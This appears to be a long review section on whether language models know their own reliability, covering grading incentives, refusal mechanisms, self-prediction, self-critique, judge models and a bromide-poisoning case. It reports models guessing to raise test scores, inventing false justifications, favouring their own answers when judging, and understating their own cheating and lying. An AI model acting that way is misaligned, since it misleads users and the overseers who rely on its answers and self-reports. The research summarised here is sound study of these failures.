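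### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

A model with information about its own reliability could say "I don't know" more often. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that developers have discouraged this.

Part of their explanation concerns pretraining. A model can't work out a stranger's birthday from general principles, so it can only know birthdays it saw in training. Alan Turing found that the share of items seen exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of how much the sample has missed. Using this idea, Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no errors. A base model could avoid these mistakes by always writing "I don't know", but it would then predict text poorly.

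Post-training could teach the model to write "I don't know" only when it should, but most tests of language models discourage this. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". If the model's best answer has a probability c of being right, the expected scores are:

- answering: c × 1 + (1 − c) × 0 = c
- "I don't know": 0

If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, a model should guess whenever it has any chance of being right. Suppose it knows the answers to 60 questions out of 100 and has a one-in-ten chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It scores 60 if it admits it doesn't know the other 40, and about 64 if it guesses. Guessing improves its score on a leaderboard, but it also gives about 36 wrong answers instead of none.

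Now suppose each wrong answer costs L points. The expected score for answering becomes c − (1 − c)L, which is above zero only if:

c > L / (1 + L)

To make "I don't know" the better choice below a confidence of t, a test should therefore set the penalty at L = t / (1 − t). The table applies this to a model that is 60% sure of its answer:

| Penalty for an error | Confidence needed to answer | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
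|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 0% | 0.60 | answer |
| 1 | above 50% | 0.20 | answer |
| 3 | above 75% | −0.60 | "I don't know" |
| 9 | above 90% | −3.00 | "I don't know" |

(The 2025 paper gives the penalty for 75% as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". A later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), compares two OpenAI models on a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered nearly everything and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors, but o4-mini answered slightly more questions correctly.

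They also tried a simple remedy on four leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice, compared its two answers, and declined to answer if they disagreed. This reduced errors in every model, which suggests that repeating a question gives some information about reliability, whether or not it measures the model's credences. But it also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question itself, so that a model can decide whether a guess is worth the risk. OpenAI argues in its own summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, that adding a few special tests will not help while the main scoreboards reward lucky guesses.

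The derivation shows what a score-maximising test-taker should do, but not how much of the guessing in real models comes from grading rather than from, for example, human raters who prefer confident answers. It also shows how poorly the usual grading suits advice. Kalai and colleagues note that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift. If a wrong answer about cleaning products does 99 times as much harm as a right one does good, a chatbot should answer only when it is more than 99% sure.

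### When a familiar name switches off a refusal

Researchers have found some of the internal signals that help determine whether a model answers a question. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), by Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, examined small Gemma 2 models as they processed the names of athletes, films, songs and cities. One set of signals responded to names the model could recall facts about, and another responded to unfamiliar names. Strengthening the "unknown" signal made a chat model refuse questions about familiar names, while strengthening the "known" signal made it invent facts about unfamiliar ones.

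In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declined questions by default, but a familiar name suppressed this response. The model did not recognise the name Michael Batkin, and when the researchers asked which sport he plays, it declined to say. After they activated the signals for a known answer, it said he played chess.

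The mechanism can also fail without any interference. When asked for a paper by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. His name was apparently familiar enough to suppress the refusal, although the model could not recall his papers. The signal tracks familiarity with a name, which often but not always comes with knowledge of the relevant fact. A signal of this kind would probably not stop a model from guessing how bleach reacts with an obscure descaler, because bleach is a familiar name.

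### How often leading models guess

Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models independently, measures guessing with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those it declined. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, 20 wrongly and declines 20, its rate is 50%. In September 2026, the firm reported a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its maximum effort setting, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

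Artificial Analysis also reports that GPT-6 Astra's accuracy did not fall, so a developer can sharply reduce guessing without losing correct answers. Even so, GPT-6 Astra gave a wrong answer instead of declining on about half of the questions it did not answer correctly.

A model that declined every question would score 0%, so a low rate does not prove self-knowledge. The test's main score avoids this problem. According to Artificial Analysis, it rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores refusals. It runs from −100 to 100, and 0 means equal numbers of right and wrong answers. In Kalai and colleagues' terms, the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, so a model should guess only if it is more than 50% sure. That threshold may be reasonable for trivia, but it is far too low for advice about toxic gas.

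### Whether models know their own weaknesses

It would also help if a model knew its general strengths and weaknesses. Then, before a user asks a question, it could warn them that it is, say, better at chemistry than at reading labels in blurry photographs. Kim and Moon (2026) tested this in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, using models that take in images as well as text. They described a kind of task, such as counting objects or reading charts, gave two examples, and asked the model what percentage of 100 such questions it would get right.

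On average, 26 open models predicted they would score 84% and scored 72%. Some of the strongest proprietary models underestimated themselves, Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 18 percentage points. A model could also predict its overall score accurately and still misjudge a particular task. GPT-6.1 Terra predicted 86% overall and scored 87%, but it expected to do worst at finding details in large images, where it scored 94%.

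Kim and Moon then compared the kinds of task in pairs. The open models' predictions identified the harder of the two only 52% of the time, about as often as guessing would. Comparing the other models' average accuracy on each identified it 94% of the time, because most kinds of task that are hard for one model are hard for all. The open models lacked even general knowledge of which tasks are difficult.

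The results were different once the models started answering questions. Kim and Moon had each model answer five questions of each kind, without telling it whether it was right, and averaged the probabilities that it gave its own answers. These averages gave some indication of where a model was weaker than one would expect from other models' results. The correlation was modest, at 0.26, but it was positive for 23 of the 26 open models. The confidence that the models stated in words after each answer contained little of this information.

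#### Predicting one's own behaviour

A model might know its habits better than its abilities. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured how 12 models behaved in nine tests, which covered matters such as giving way to a user's objections, cheating on tasks and lying under pressure. They then asked the models to predict their own behaviour and checked whether the predictions came from self-knowledge. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual behaviour, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one:

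| Information provided | Model predicting itself | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 (same question about AI agents in general) |
| Record of the model's past behaviour | 0.19 | 0.28 (another model reading the same record) |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 (same question about AI agents in general) |

More information improved predictions of a model's behaviour, but the model had no advantage in predicting itself. Claude Sonnet 4 made better use of another model's record than that model did. Averaging how other models had behaved gave a correlation of 0.53 without consulting the model. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the models apply a general theory of how AI assistants behave to themselves, with a bias in their own favour. The models' estimates for harmful behaviours were 0.15 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the question was about themselves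 than when it was about AI agents in general.

One of the nine tests measured ability, but the models agreed so closely on which subjects were hard that the test could show little about whether any model knew its own particular strengths and weaknesses. The study is therefore better evidence about conduct than about accuracy, though conduct also matters for advice. When Blandfort and Pawar asked Llama 3.3 70B how often it would abandon a correct answer after a user objected, it said 0% for every subject, which was untrue. A user therefore learns little by asking a chatbot whether it will stand by a warning about chlorine gas.

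#### Learning from feedback

People often discover their weaknesses when others point them out, and *LADDER* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with 18 models. Each model answered multiple-choice questions from 20 academic subjects in sessions of 50, and simulated users commented on the answers. The users were sometimes wrong and sometimes gave no usable verdict. The model then estimated its accuracy in each subject.

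Of the 18 models, 15 gave less accurate estimates after reading the feedback than they did with no record. GLM-5's average error rose from about 10 percentage points to 43. The three models that improved had started with larger errors, and one of them, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, had underestimated itself by 68 points.

Poor feedback explains much of this. When Yin and colleagues gave three models complete and correct feedback on their answers, two of them estimated their accuracy almost perfectly and the third, the small Qwen2.5-7B, was off by about 17 points. So a capable model can judge its accuracy from good feedback but is easily misled by bad feedback. Feedback on everyday advice is usually incomplete and unreliable. Few users come back to say whether a stain came out, and those who thank the chatbot may not know that its answer was wrong.

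#### Predicting the judge

Advice usually can't be marked right or wrong the way answers to trivia and multiple-choice questions can. In *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) asked a small base model, Qwen3-4B, to answer open-ended requests and predict how GPT-5.4 would score its answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Given a few examples in the prompt, Qwen3-4B predicted the scores well above chance, with agreement between 0.50 and 0.70, where 1 is perfect.

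Training on only 160 different examples raised agreement on the two harder sets of requests from about 0.5 to 0.61, without making the answers worse. Because so few examples were enough, Zhang and colleagues argue that the training brought out an ability the model already had from pretraining. The improvement also held for judge models not used in the training.

This extends the evidence from facts to something more like advice, but the model is predicting another model's opinion. If GPT-5.4 approves of a dangerous cleaning tip, a model that correctly predicts the approval has learned nothing about the danger. Testing several judges does not remove the problem, because judges that share a mistaken belief would agree with one another.

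### Metacognition that rarely reaches the text

Quattrociocchi and colleagues' claim that language models lack metacognition entirely is false as stated. In 2022, models' probabilities distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones, and training made the distinction clearer. The internal signals for known and unknown names are stronger evidence, because changing them changes whether a model answers or declines. Like the internal directions that distinguish true statements from false ones in some domains, these signals came from training on text, without any contact with what the text describes.

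A defender of the claim could argue that metacognition requires more than a signal of whether an answer is likely to be right. Much of what looks like self-knowledge may be knowledge of which questions are hard in general, as Kadavath and colleagues acknowledged about their own predictor. They found that models predicted their own success only slightly better than another model's. If metacognition means knowledge specific to oneself, today's models have little of it, and what they say about themselves is a poor guide to how much they have.

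For someone who wants advice, though, a warning that a question is hard is useful whether it is hard for one model or all of them. A larger problem is that users see the model's wording but rarely the more informative signals behind it. Developers could close some of this gap by using answer probabilities or repeated attempts to decide when a chatbot should search, ask or decline. These signals would not show which part of an answer was wrong, and they offer little protection against a mistake the chatbot makes consistently and with high probability, as it may if the same dangerous tip appears on many web pages.

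## Whether a model can find the faults in its own answer

Suppose a chatbot writes a cleaning routine that tells the user to wipe the tiles with vinegar and then spray them with bleach. Low confidence might show that something is wrong, but to find the fault, the chatbot must reread the routine and notice that two steps that look harmless separately are dangerous together. Researchers call this kind of review self-critique, whether or not the model then rewrites the answer. A "judge model" is a model that grades answers, either its own or another model's.

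### When checking is easier than answering

Finding the factors of a large number can take a long search, but checking a proposed pair takes one multiplication. Some advice is also easier to check than to produce. Scanning a finished menu for peanuts, for example, is much easier than planning a week of meals for someone with three allergies. A model reviewing its answer can also see the whole text, whereas it wrote each word without seeing the ones that would follow.

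Checking an answer is no easier than producing it when both take the same knowledge. A model that has never seen a stranger's birthday can't confirm a proposed date. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports experiments with invented facts in which models were reliably better at verifying a fact than at producing it, but only within a certain range of exposure to it in training. Within that range, a model can presumably recognise a fact it can't yet recall, as a person may recognise a name on a list that they couldn't recall unaided.

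### Writing well and choosing badly

*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), by West and colleagues, argued that models can be worse at judging answers than their skill at writing them would suggest. The researchers compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with crowd workers on 13 sets of language tasks. One version of each task was to write an answer, such as a summary of an article, and the other was to pick the right answer from several candidates. On 10 of the 13 sets, at least one model did better than people at writing but worse than people at picking, and on 7 sets both models did.

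GPT-4 always picked the right summary when the alternatives were about other articles, but only 19% of the time when they contained subtle errors. People had written the right summaries, while GPT-4 had written the subtly wrong ones from articles in which the researchers had swapped some names. Its low score may therefore partly reflect a preference for its own style.

West and colleagues also asked the models multiple-choice questions about passages they had just written. The models often made mistakes and did worse than people who read the same passages. The researchers assumed, but did not test, that people would answer almost perfectly about their own writing. Some of the errors in their informal examples are debatable. In one, GPT-4 wrote a story about three friends building a house and, when asked, said the story suggested that the plumbing came after the walls. The researchers marked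 this wrong because pipes usually go in first, but the story mentions the walls first.

When the requirements were exact, GPT-4 was often better at checking whether a sentence met them than at writing one that did. For example, it had trouble writing a ten-word sentence with "soft" as the third word, "beach" as the seventh and "math" as the last.

#### Grading trivia

In *The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2024), models answered 905 trivia questions and graded one another's answers. GPT-4 answered 88% of the questions correctly but correctly graded only 80% of the other models' answers. Most of the gap came from grading one weak model, Vicuna-13b, which often added new questions to its answers. GPT-4 also marked about 7.7% of its own correct answers as something other than correct.

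PaLM-2, a Google model, scored slightly higher at grading (70%) than at answering (66%), but its grades were not very useful because it accepted nearly every answer. On questions it had answered correctly, it caught only 51 of 313 wrong answers from other models. GPT-4 caught 460 of 578.

If answering and judging draw on the same knowledge, a model should judge best on the questions it can answer. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, tested this with 11 judge models. For each question, they recorded whether the judge could answer it and whether it graded a weaker model's answer correctly. They calculated the correlation between the two, controlling for whether the weaker model's answer was right. Of 33 correlations, 25 were below 0.3 and none was above 0.5. The adjustment was necessary because the judges graded answers as correct too often, by 11 to 22 percentage points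 on average.

Some of these correlations may be low because the judges could answer nearly every question in one of the datasets, which left little variation to measure. Across whole datasets, models that were better at answering questions were generally better judges. But a model's ability to answer a particular question only modestly predicted whether it would grade an answer to that question correctly.

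Lin and colleagues strengthened the link by giving each judge its own answer to compare with the one it was grading, which raised the average correlation by about 0.35. But a judge whose own answer is wrong may then reject a right one. On a broad set of exam questions, the method beat ordinary judging only for models that could answer more than half of the questions. It also helps little when a model critiques itself, because if the chatbot makes the same mistake about bleach in both answers, comparing them will not reveal it.

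### Rejecting an error it has just made

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, found that models often stated falsehoods they could recognise as false. They asked GPT-4 whether 9,677 is a prime number. It said no and claimed that 13 × 745 = 9,677. When they asked in a new session whether 13 is a factor of 9,677, it correctly said no.

The researchers attribute these errors partly to the models answering before they reason. GPT-4 and ChatGPT nearly always began with "Yes" or "No", although a transformer can't reliably test whether a large number is prime in the single pass that produces the first word. Once the models had written "No", they had to justify it to stay coherent, so they invented factors. The researchers found the same pattern in questions about US senators and airline routes. When the models were shown their false claims separately,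 ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own and GPT-4 rejected 87%. This test included only false claims, so it doesn't show how many true ones the models would have rejected.

Asking the models to think step by step before answering removed most of the errors, including all of those on the senator questions. When GPT-4 still got an answer wrong, however, it nearly always supported the answer with a claim it could recognise as false.

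*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) later found a similar difference and named it the self-correction blind spot. According to the summary in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), models corrected errors in text attributed to a user or a tool but failed to correct identical errors in their own output. The blind-spot rate averaged 64.5% across 14 open models. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced this rate by 89.3%, which suggests that the models could often have corrected themselves but did not start to.

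Authorship is only part of the explanation. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) gave a model wrong answers of varying plausibility to verify. The model accepted 31% of the most plausible ones, 11% of less plausible ones and 2% of those unrelated to the question. In the small Qwen 2.5 7B, a probe of the activations just after an answer predicted whether the model would recognise its own error with an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.65 for the answer's probability and the model's stated confidence combined. The activations therefore contained information relevant to the check that was mostly missing from the other two measures.

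### Revising without new information

Language models can become less accurate when they review their own answers. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes tests in which a model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems and then answered again. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two. On common-sense questions, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round, probably because the request to look for problems encouraged it to switch to another plausible option.

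Earlier studies had reported gains from the same kind of review, but they had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop, which kept it from changing answers that were already right. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-3.5 corrected some of its wrong answers, and its score on the mathematics problems rose from 75.9% to 84.3%.

Three copies of ChatGPT also debated their answers. After two rounds, which took nine responses, the copies were right 83.0% of the time. Taking the most common of nine independent answers gave 88.2%, so most of the debate's benefit seems to have come from having several attempts rather than from the criticism.

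#### Why good models gain less

Whether a review helps depends on how many answers were right to begin with. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, expresses the change in accuracy as:

Δ = (1 − A) × R − A × H

Whether reviewing its own answers makes a model more accurate depends on how accurate its first answers are, what share of the wrong ones it corrects, and what share of the right ones it makes wrong. Suppose a review corrects 30% of wrong answers and makes 5% of right ones wrong. The model's accuracy rises by 12.5 percentage points if it starts at 50%, but falls by 1.5 points if it starts at 90%.

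Zhang tested 29 open models, including some trained to write out their reasoning, and always accepted their revisions. Accuracy fell in 20 of 28 cases on a reading test, in 10 of 28 on school mathematics and in 9 of 26 on a test of causal inference. Two of the reasoning-trained models show the effect of the starting point on the mathematics problems:

| Model | First answers right | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Change in accuracy |
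|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 1,049 of 1,319 | 130 of 270 | 44 of 1,049 | +6.5 points |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 1,220 of 1,319 | 27 of 99 | 31 of 1,220 | −0.3 points |

A length limit cut off about half of Phi-4's initial reasoning traces, so the table may not show how Phi-4 would perform with a higher limit. The errors that remain in a strong model's answers may also be harder to fix. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that GPT-3.5 and a Claude model corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger DeepSeek model, and proposes that stronger models make "deeper" errors.

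### What reasoning training changed

Reasoning-trained models can do much of their checking before they answer. They don't have to commit to "Yes" or "No" in the first word, and they can abandon a false step in their reasoning. When models judged their own examples of concepts in separate queries, the two reasoning-trained models contradicted themselves far less often than GPT-4o.

They are also much better at checking difficult work. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, collected 200 solutions to recent competition problems in mathematics, written by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Mathematicians and other trained annotators spent more than 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps. Judge models then had to identify which solutions were correct throughout. The scores below average the share of correct solutions that a judge accepted and the share of faulty ones that it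 rejected, so that guessing would give 50%:

| Judge | Score on whole solutions | Score on finding the first faulty step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.7% | 70.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.9% | 52.4% |

GPT-4.1, which does not produce a long reasoning trace, accepted almost everything as correct. Its scores on individual steps imply that it caught only about one faulty step in seven. Even GPT-5 was better at telling that a proof was faulty than at finding where it first went wrong. These models date from 2025, and later ones have proved theorems well beyond this level.

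Models can also be trained specifically to check answers. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that after such training, even small models became much more accurate at verifying their own solutions, and better at solving problems and judging other models' work. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) describes a method in which models write their reasoning as separate thoughts, look for the faulty one and restart from the last correct one. Used without outside help, the method matched or beat current methods that rewrite the whole answer. The 2023 conclusion that models can't correct their own reasoning therefore no longer holds in general, although simply asking a model to check its answer again can still make the answer worse.

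### Making the same mistake twice

A writer and a judge share an error when the same false belief leads one to produce a dangerous cleaning routine and the other to approve it. Self-preference is a different problem, in which a judge favours its own text whether or not it is right. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), by Panickssery and colleagues, reports that judge models can recognise text they wrote and that they favour it.

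*Verification Mirage* (2026) examined whether a model's errors in answering questions about medical images were connected to its errors in judging answers. It considered only wrong answers, so every acceptance was a mistake. All six judge models accepted their own wrong answers more often than other models' wrong answers, after accounting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were. Both shared error and self-preference could produce this pattern. Rewording an answer might reduce self-preference by hiding which model wrote it, but would not correct a false belief that the writer and judge share. Using a different model as the judge may help with both problems, unless that model learned the same mistake from the same web pages.

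A worked example shows how much shared errors can matter. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are bad, and its check wrongly rejects 45 of the 900 good ones:

| | Independent check | Check that shares the chatbot's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Bad answers caught | 70 | 20 |
| Bad answers passed | 30 | 80 |
| Good answers passed | 855 | 855 |
| Share of passed answers that are bad | 30 / 885 = 3.4% | 80 / 935 = 8.6% |

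Without any check, 10% of the answers would be bad. The independent check removes most of that risk, while the chatbot's self-check leaves nearly all of it. Of the 65 answers the self-check rejects, 45 are good. Repeating it may not help much, because the chatbot tends to believe the 80 bad answers that got through. A table of incompatible chemicals that caught half of those 80 and rejected no good answers would cut the share of bad answers to 4.5%.

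### What sways a judge

*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) tested whether a model judges an answer differently when it also sees the reasoning behind it. The small model Qwen3-8B answered 500 factual questions and got 23.2% right. When it judged its own answers, it accepted 57.8% as correct if it saw the answers alone and 88.0% if it also saw the reasoning. The reasoning was fluent and seemed to support the answers, even when it began with a false claim.

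Claude Sonnet 4.5 became stricter instead, passing 43.0% of the answers without the reasoning and 18.8% with it. Its verdicts were right more often overall because most of the answers were wrong, but it also rejected 44% of the right answers, up from about 9%. Stronger judges could also be misled, and all the judges passed more answers when the reasoning came from the more capable DeepSeek-V3.1.

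Tu and colleagues also inserted four true but irrelevant sentences, such as one about the Earth's orbit, at the start of Qwen3-8B's reasoning. GPT-4o's pass rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4%, although the answers had not changed. The judges in these experiments had to give a verdict immediately, and they might have been harder to sway if they had first worked through the question themselves.

The effect did not depend on a judge recognizing the answer as its own. On another set of answers, Qwen3-8B passed 61.4% when it judged them immediately after writing them and 61.7% when given the same kind of material as an outside judge. A developer who uses a weak model for self-critique may therefore get better results by showing it only the answer.

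#### Missing the same fault as writer and judge

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested whether models are bad at judging answers they can't improve. They took good answers to difficult requests and put a fault in each. In one case, they changed a database command so that it would delete all users instead of only inactive ones. Models then tried to improve the answers, with or without feedback from a simulated user.

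Gemini 3 Flash next had to choose between two revisions by a smaller model, only one of which had fixed the fault. It chose correctly 87.7% of the time when it had been able to fix the fault without feedback, but 72.2% of the time when it had needed feedback. It was worse at recognizing a fix when it had needed help to produce one, though still fairly good.

The results were worse on real conversations. When only one of two revisions had dealt with a user's complaint, the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro chose it in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on which model had written the revisions. The judge could also declare a tie, so random guessing would not score 50%. These results are less certain because another model decided which revisions had dealt with the complaint, and its decisions agreed only weakly with a human check. Still, they suggest that a judge may choose a more polished answer over one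 that solves the user's problem.

### Recognising harmful answers

Judge models do well at recognising openly harmful text. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) tested 37 general models on 534 examples that a person had labelled. The examples included answers that encouraged injury, explained illegal acts or revealed personal information, along with harmless answers and some tests of factual accuracy. The best judge, GPT-4o, reached an F1 score of 0.96 when it reasoned step by step. Several open models with at least 32 billion weights also agreed closely with the human labels.

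GPT-4o wrote the answers about personal information and some of the answers to a set of attacks on safety rules, so it was partly judging its own work. But its overall score combines those judgments with many more on other models' answers, so we can't tell from it whether GPT-4o was more lenient with itself.

Biskupski and Kleber also asked six models to review their own verdicts. The reviews made nearly all the results worse, though GPT-4o's score fell by only 0.01. Some models, such as Llama 3.3, occasionally refused to judge harmful text.

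The high scores may not carry over to ordinary advice. A friendly cleaning routine with two steps that are dangerous together doesn't look harmful the way a request for help with extortion does. To recognise the danger, a judge needs the knowledge of chemistry that the writer lacked or failed to use.

### Training on self-critique

Developers can use a model's judgements to change its later answers. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic described how it trained an assistant to be less harmful using a short list of written principles and no human labels for harm. The method has two stages:

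1. The model answers a request that invites a harmful reply. It then criticises its answer in the light of a principle and rewrites it. Developers train the model on the rewritten answers.
2. The model produces pairs of answers, and a model chooses the better one according to a principle. Developers train a reward model on these choices and use it to adjust the assistant.

Anthropic used human ratings for helpfulness but replaced them for harmlessness. The researchers wanted to supervise models without having people read and label every harmful answer, and to make the training rules easier to inspect.

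Huang and colleagues' results don't show that Constitutional AI must fail. They found that some apparent gains from self-correction came from instructions that appeared only in the request for a review, and that putting those instructions in the original request worked better. Constitutional AI has a similar effect through training, since the principles used in the review come to influence the first answer. It also asks the model whether an answer breaks a stated rule, which may be easier than asking whether a calculation is right.

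More recent methods train models to check solutions as well as to follow principles. Zhang's 2026 study cites reinforcement learning that teaches models to verify and correct their own responses, and the work on learning to self-verify takes a similar approach. Training can penalise a model for approving its own mistakes when the reward comes from a known correct answer. If the reward comes only from another model's assessment, a shared error can pass into the next model. For example, a critic model that wrongly treats vinegar as making bleach safer may mark a correct warning against mixing them as needlessly alarming, and training would then make such warnings rarer.

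Training can also eliminate a model's advantage at checking answers over writing them. *The Future of Facts* describes a theory in which repeated self-improvement closes this gap. Once a model's first answers reflect everything its critic can detect, further self-critique no longer improves the model.

### Checks from outside the model

A calculator can expose a model's mistake because it computes the answer independently. Given 13 × 745, it returns 9,685 regardless of the model's explanation. Likewise, a program's tests can fail even if the model's answer confidently states that the code works, and the proof language Lean can reject a proof that the model rated as correct.

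Such checks help find the mistake, which is where self-correction is weakest. In the study that had models write separate thoughts, a perfect outside check of whether the answer was right raised the success of self-correction by 15% to 31%. *SAFE* (2026) uses an imperfect check for questions that require several pieces of evidence. A separate model compares each step of the reasoning with the documents provided and reports unsupported steps to the model writing the answer. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) points out that gains from outside feedback don't show that a model can find its own mistakes. For someone who needs sound advice, though, having the check matters more than whether the model can find the mistakes itself.

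An outside check covers only what somebody has written down in a form it can use. A program can pass every test and still fail in a case nobody tested, and Lean can verify a proof, but not that the theorem is the one the mathematician wanted. A table of incompatible chemicals would catch vinegar followed by bleach, but wouldn't help if the user had poured an unlabelled descaler into the vinegar bottle.

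User feedback can help models fix faults in their answers. In the real conversations that Don-Yehiya and colleagues studied, feedback raised the share of complaints that Gemini 3 Flash resolved from 70% to 89%, and the share that the small Qwen3-8B resolved from 26% to 53%. Feedback works well for a recipe or a piece of code, which the user can try and report back on. But if a model advises mixing bleach and vinegar, the fumes might harm the user before they can report a problem.

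## Judging advice for a particular person

A 60-year-old man poisoned himself with bromide after consulting ChatGPT about removing chloride from his diet. According to *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report from the hospital that treated him, he had read about the harmful effects of table salt, which is sodium chloride. Everything he found was about eating less sodium, so he decided to eliminate chloride instead. For three months he replaced his salt with sodium bromide bought online. He then went to an emergency department and said his neighbour was poisoning him, and within a day of admission he was hallucinating. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 230 times the normal upper limit. He recovered after three weeks in hospital.

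The man had read in ChatGPT's answers that bromide can replace chloride. His doctors think the answers were probably about some other use, such as cleaning. Bromide may be a good substitute in a cleaning product, but it is dangerous in food, even though the words "chloride", "bromide" and "replace" mean the same in both cases.

Nobody can confirm what advice he got from ChatGPT, because the doctors never saw the conversation. They inferred from the dates that he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what chloride can be replaced with, the answer included bromide and a note that context matters. It included no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know, which they presume a medical professional would ask.

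The retest shows how the advice could have gone wrong, but it doesn't establish what happened in the man's case. If he said he wanted something to eat, the model either lacked knowledge about bromide or failed to use it. If he asked only about chloride, the model lacked information about his situation. If it warned him and he overlooked the warning, the failure was one of communication. In each case, the model could have understood the word "bromide".

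The hospital was missing the same information, because the man did not at first mention taking anything. His blood tests provided the clue. Doctors routinely calculate the anion gap, a comparison of the main salts in the blood that normally gives a positive number:

anion gap = sodium − (chloride + bicarbonate) = 141 − (126 + 36) = −21

The laboratory's chloride test also reacts to high levels of bromide, so it had reported too much chloride in a man who had stopped eating chloride. The doctors consulted poison specialists and concluded that bromide was the most likely cause. Like a chatbot, they couldn't see what the man ate at home, but they could order a test whose result didn't depend on what he chose to tell them.

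### What people tell a chatbot, and what they take from it

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) measured how much information gets lost between a person and a chatbot. The study randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to four groups. Three groups used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

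Each participant played the patient in one or two of ten written scenarios. They chose a course of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

When the models received the full scenario, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group did better than the people with chatbots, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. The conversations show that information was lost at two points:

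| Stage | Cases with at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% |
| Model's messages to the participant | 65.7% to 73.2%, depending on the model |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% |

The first loss occurred partly because people left out information. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message gave only some of the necessary information, and the person mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. The scenario contained these facts, but the participant may not have known they mattered. Doctors interview patients because patients may not know which facts to mention.

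The second loss occurred after a model had named a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they chose only slightly better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random. Their shorter lists also explain part of the drop, since one match was enough for a list to count as correct. One participant justified a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

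#### A sudden headache

Two participants asked GPT-4o about the same scenario, a bleed around the brain. Both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The model told one to lie down in a dark room and correctly told the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistent advice in response to very similar messages.

Only the second participant said that the headache had come on suddenly. A sudden, severe headache is a classic warning sign of such a bleed, so the missing information explains part of the difference between the answers. But the model already had enough information to recommend urgent care to the first participant, because a severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also mean meningitis. It could also have asked how the headache started.

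#### Knowing the illness but not the urgency

The models could usually name an illness that fitted the symptoms, but they were much worse at judging how quickly the patient needed help. Given the full scenario, they chose the right course of action in only 56.3% of cases. Poor communication can't explain these errors, because the models had all the relevant information. Participants using the models chose correctly in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about the same as the control group.

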